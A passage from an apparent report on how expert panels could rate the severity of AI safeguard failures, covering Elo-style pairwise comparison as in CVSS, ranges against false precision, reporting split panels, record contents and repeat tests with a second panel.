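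Votes are more useful for harms that are hard to price, such as a hospital turning patients away. A developer could also have experts rate typical cases in advance, as the medical method does. For example, combining four kinds of safeguard, four lengths of outage, three shares of exposed traffic and three states of the remaining safeguards gives 144 cases. If experts rated these before any failure occurred, they wouldn't know whose product a low rating would help.

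Someone would have to check such a grid for contradictions, like a longer outage rated lower than a shorter one. A Spanish panel on heart procedures met again to resolve 90 possible contradictions among about 2,000 patient descriptions. The grid would also go out of date as AI models changed. Fitch and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where new techniques can make old ratings obsolete.

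### Ranking failures by comparison

Experts can also compare failures with one another, which may be easier than judging one on its own. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for software flaws, uses such comparisons. It gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10 and a band from low to critical.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how experts shaped the scores. CVSS describes a flaw by features such as how an attacker reaches the system and what they can damage. These features can combine in about 15 million ways, far too many for experts to rank. The designers therefore sorted the combinations into 270 groups and asked experts which group in a pair was more severe. The 270 groups form 36,315 possible pairs.

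A program then ranked the groups with the Elo method, which turns the results of chess games into ratings for players. The group judged more severe in each comparison counts as the winner. The difference between two groups' ratings predicts how often an expert would call the higher-rated one more severe. In the usual chess version, a group rated 100 points higher would be called more severe about 64% of the time.

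The ranking doesn't determine where "high" ends and "critical" begins, so five of the more than 30 members of the group that maintains CVSS marked the three boundaries between bands, and the group averaged their marks. Another program then spread the groups of flaws over the scores available in each band.

Elo points measure how consistently experts rank one flaw above another, and are a poor measure of how much worse it is. Every expert would rank both a $2 million loss and a $1 billion loss above a $1 million loss, so two large differences in points can represent very different amounts of harm. FIRST itself warns against using the basic CVSS score alone to assess risk, because the score leaves out who is likely to attack and where the software is in use. Under the definition of severity as added risk, the basic score is only one input to a severity rating.

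The US standards institute NIST (2022) tested whether the formula behind CVSS version 3 matches the opinions of the experts who maintain it, and found that it does, within the limits of its measurements. This does not show that flaws with higher scores do more damage.

Comparisons could still provide a quick check on an AI severity rating. If a developer had already rated ten findings, an expert could place a new one among them with at most four comparisons. For the invented finding, the organiser might ask whether it added more risk than an earlier two-hour outage on all traffic. If the expert placed it among the minor findings but its calculated rating was serious, the organiser would have to find out why.

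### The charge of false precision

Critics can object that a figure of $6.8 million implies knowledge that nobody has. The organiser can partly answer this by rounding the figure and giving a range, such as "about $7 million, with a 90% range from $8,000 to $20 million". The top of that range is 2,500 times the bottom, so few readers will mistake the estimate for a measurement. Reporting only the word "serious" doesn't remove the problem, because the band it refers to still has exact limits.

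The objection that the range itself is unreliable is harder to answer. Experts often give ranges that are too narrow, and there are no past outcomes for correcting this panel's range. If the 95% quantile should have been $40 million, the chance that the finding is critical rises from 9% to about 13%, while the mean triples. The band probabilities are therefore more reliable than the mean, though neither is exact.

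Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* that risk estimates should inform decisions but not be the sole basis for them. They consider limits on risk more principled than limits on a model's capabilities, but think current risk estimates are too unreliable to use alone. They recommend that companies use acceptable levels of risk to help set capability limits, and base decisions mainly on those limits.

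Murray and colleagues (2025) give numbers a larger role, arguing that numbers let decision makers set and enforce limits on risk. They point to aviation, where the US regulator requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But aviation, like nuclear power, has failure records that AI safeguards lack, so the more cautious approach of giving numbers a smaller role seems right for severity ratings for now.

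A rating band could set a minimum response. A serious rating might require the developer to repair the safeguard, search for similar gaps and inform the regulator. Managers could do more without giving a reason, but would have to explain in writing if they did less. The estimate would then influence the decision without settling it, and the developer couldn't ignore the estimate just because it was uncertain.

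Another response is to ask experts only for coarse answers. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues that uses probability bands covering orders of magnitude. This demands less of experts, but the imprecision grows when their estimates are multiplied. If three quantities could each lie anywhere in a tenfold band, their product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. It is better to collect numerical ranges and convert them into a band only at the end.

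### Reporting a split panel

The same mean of $6.8 million could come from a panel in which no expert puts the failure in the serious band. Suppose three experts' curves have means of $0.6 million and the other two have means of $16 million. With equal weights, the panel's mean is about $6.8 million, but three experts put the failure in the moderate band and two in the critical band.

When views differ widely, the NRC requires the final output to include each significantly different view and its basis, so that analysts can use the views separately. It also advises testing the combined result in the decision it is meant to support, to see whether the minority view would change that decision. In this case it would, because the rating would be moderate without the two experts who gave higher estimates.

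The organiser needs a test for a split, and should fix it in advance like the other rules. One adapted from the medical method would call a finding disputed if at least two of the five experts rate it two or more bands above at least two others. The published result for this panel might then read:

- **Rating:** serious, disputed.
- **Individual ratings:** three moderate, two critical.
- **Reason for the split:** the two higher experts think that an attacker probably posted the model's answers on a criminal forum.
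- **Next step:** search the main forums within 30 days and ask the panel again.

The fourth line may be the most valuable, since a search could settle a question that another day of discussion wouldn't. Until the search is done, the developer should respond as if the finding were critical, because the burden of a few extra precautions is probably small compared with the loss that two of its five experts expect.

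### What the record must contain

The final record should let an outsider repeat the calculation. According to the NRC, the record should explain why the organisers chose their procedure and list all the data they considered, including data they didn't use. In the invented finding, for example, leaving out a report on criminal forums could lower the rating without changing any figure in the record.

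The record also needs the key assumptions, each expert's estimates and reasons, the calculations, and the answers to the reviewer's comments. For the invented finding, the organiser adds the note with the rule and band limits, the first and final estimates, and the program that ran the simulation. An outsider can then check, for example, that the program used the mean where specified in the note.

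The NRC also asks what could have biased the result, how long the panel expects it to remain valid, and what would require an update. The organiser might write that the rating lapses if the developer learns that the classifier was off for longer than 14 days.

Much of this record could help attackers or identify users, so only the reviewer and the regulator can see all of it. The public gets the rating, the band probabilities and the main reasons. CVSS offers a precedent, since FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish the feature ratings behind it.

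### Testing with a second panel

Boring and colleagues warn that a single expert's estimate may not be reproducible. A panel of five should give more reproducible estimates, but the only way to know is to give the same finding to a second panel that hasn't heard the first panel's answer.

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) ran this kind of test in medicine in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*. They convened three nine-person RAND/UCLA panels for each of two procedures, restoring blood flow to the heart and hysterectomy, and drew the members at random from lists of experts nominated by medical societies. The heart panels agreed with one another on 94% to 96% of the patient descriptions about whether the procedure was inappropriate, and the hysterectomy panels agreed on 70% to 88%.

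High agreement can mean little when one answer is much more common than the other. Two panels that each called 5% of cases inappropriate at random would agree on 90.5% of cases. Shekelle and colleagues also calculated kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.5 for inappropriate use of both procedures and 0.83 for necessary heart procedures.

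When they applied the panels' ratings to real patients, the share of procedures judged inappropriate varied by 100%, so one panel's standards could imply about twice as much overuse as another's. They concluded that the ratings may help compare groups of patients but should not alone determine an individual's care. *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012), which Shekelle co-wrote, was more favourable. But measuring overuse also involves judging groups, whereas a severity rating concerns a single case.

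Fitch and colleagues suggest the method may be most reliable when panels have solid evidence. If so, panels rating AI safeguard failures could agree less often than the heart panels did.

#### A repeat test for severity ratings

A fair test for the invented finding would draw both panels at random from the same pool, with one expert from each field on each panel. A different organiser would run the second panel under the same rules. If both panels used the same evidence pack, the test would show how much the result depends on the people. If the second organiser compiled her own pack, the test would cover more of the process, including the choice of facts.

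Repeating a rating once can't show much, because two panels that chose bands at random with the probabilities in the first table would still agree 29% of the time. Even if two panels agreed on 14 out of 20 findings, the true rate of agreement could be from about 46% to 88%. At a day and a half per expert for each finding, two panels of five would need 300 working days to rate 20 findings. A group of developers could spread this work out by repeating a small random sample of ratings each year.

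The organisers should compare the panels' figures as well as their bands. Means of $9 million and $11 million are close but fall in different tenfold bands, while means of $1.1 million and $9 million share a band despite an eightfold difference. Results that differ by a factor of three would be in quite good agreement for such uncertain quantities, but they would fall in different bands nearly half the time.

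Comparing the three parts would show where a difference between the panels came from. If the panels agreed on the number of attackers and the damage per success but differed tenfold on the chance of extra damage, better evidence on what attackers do with a model's answers would probably be more useful than a third panel.
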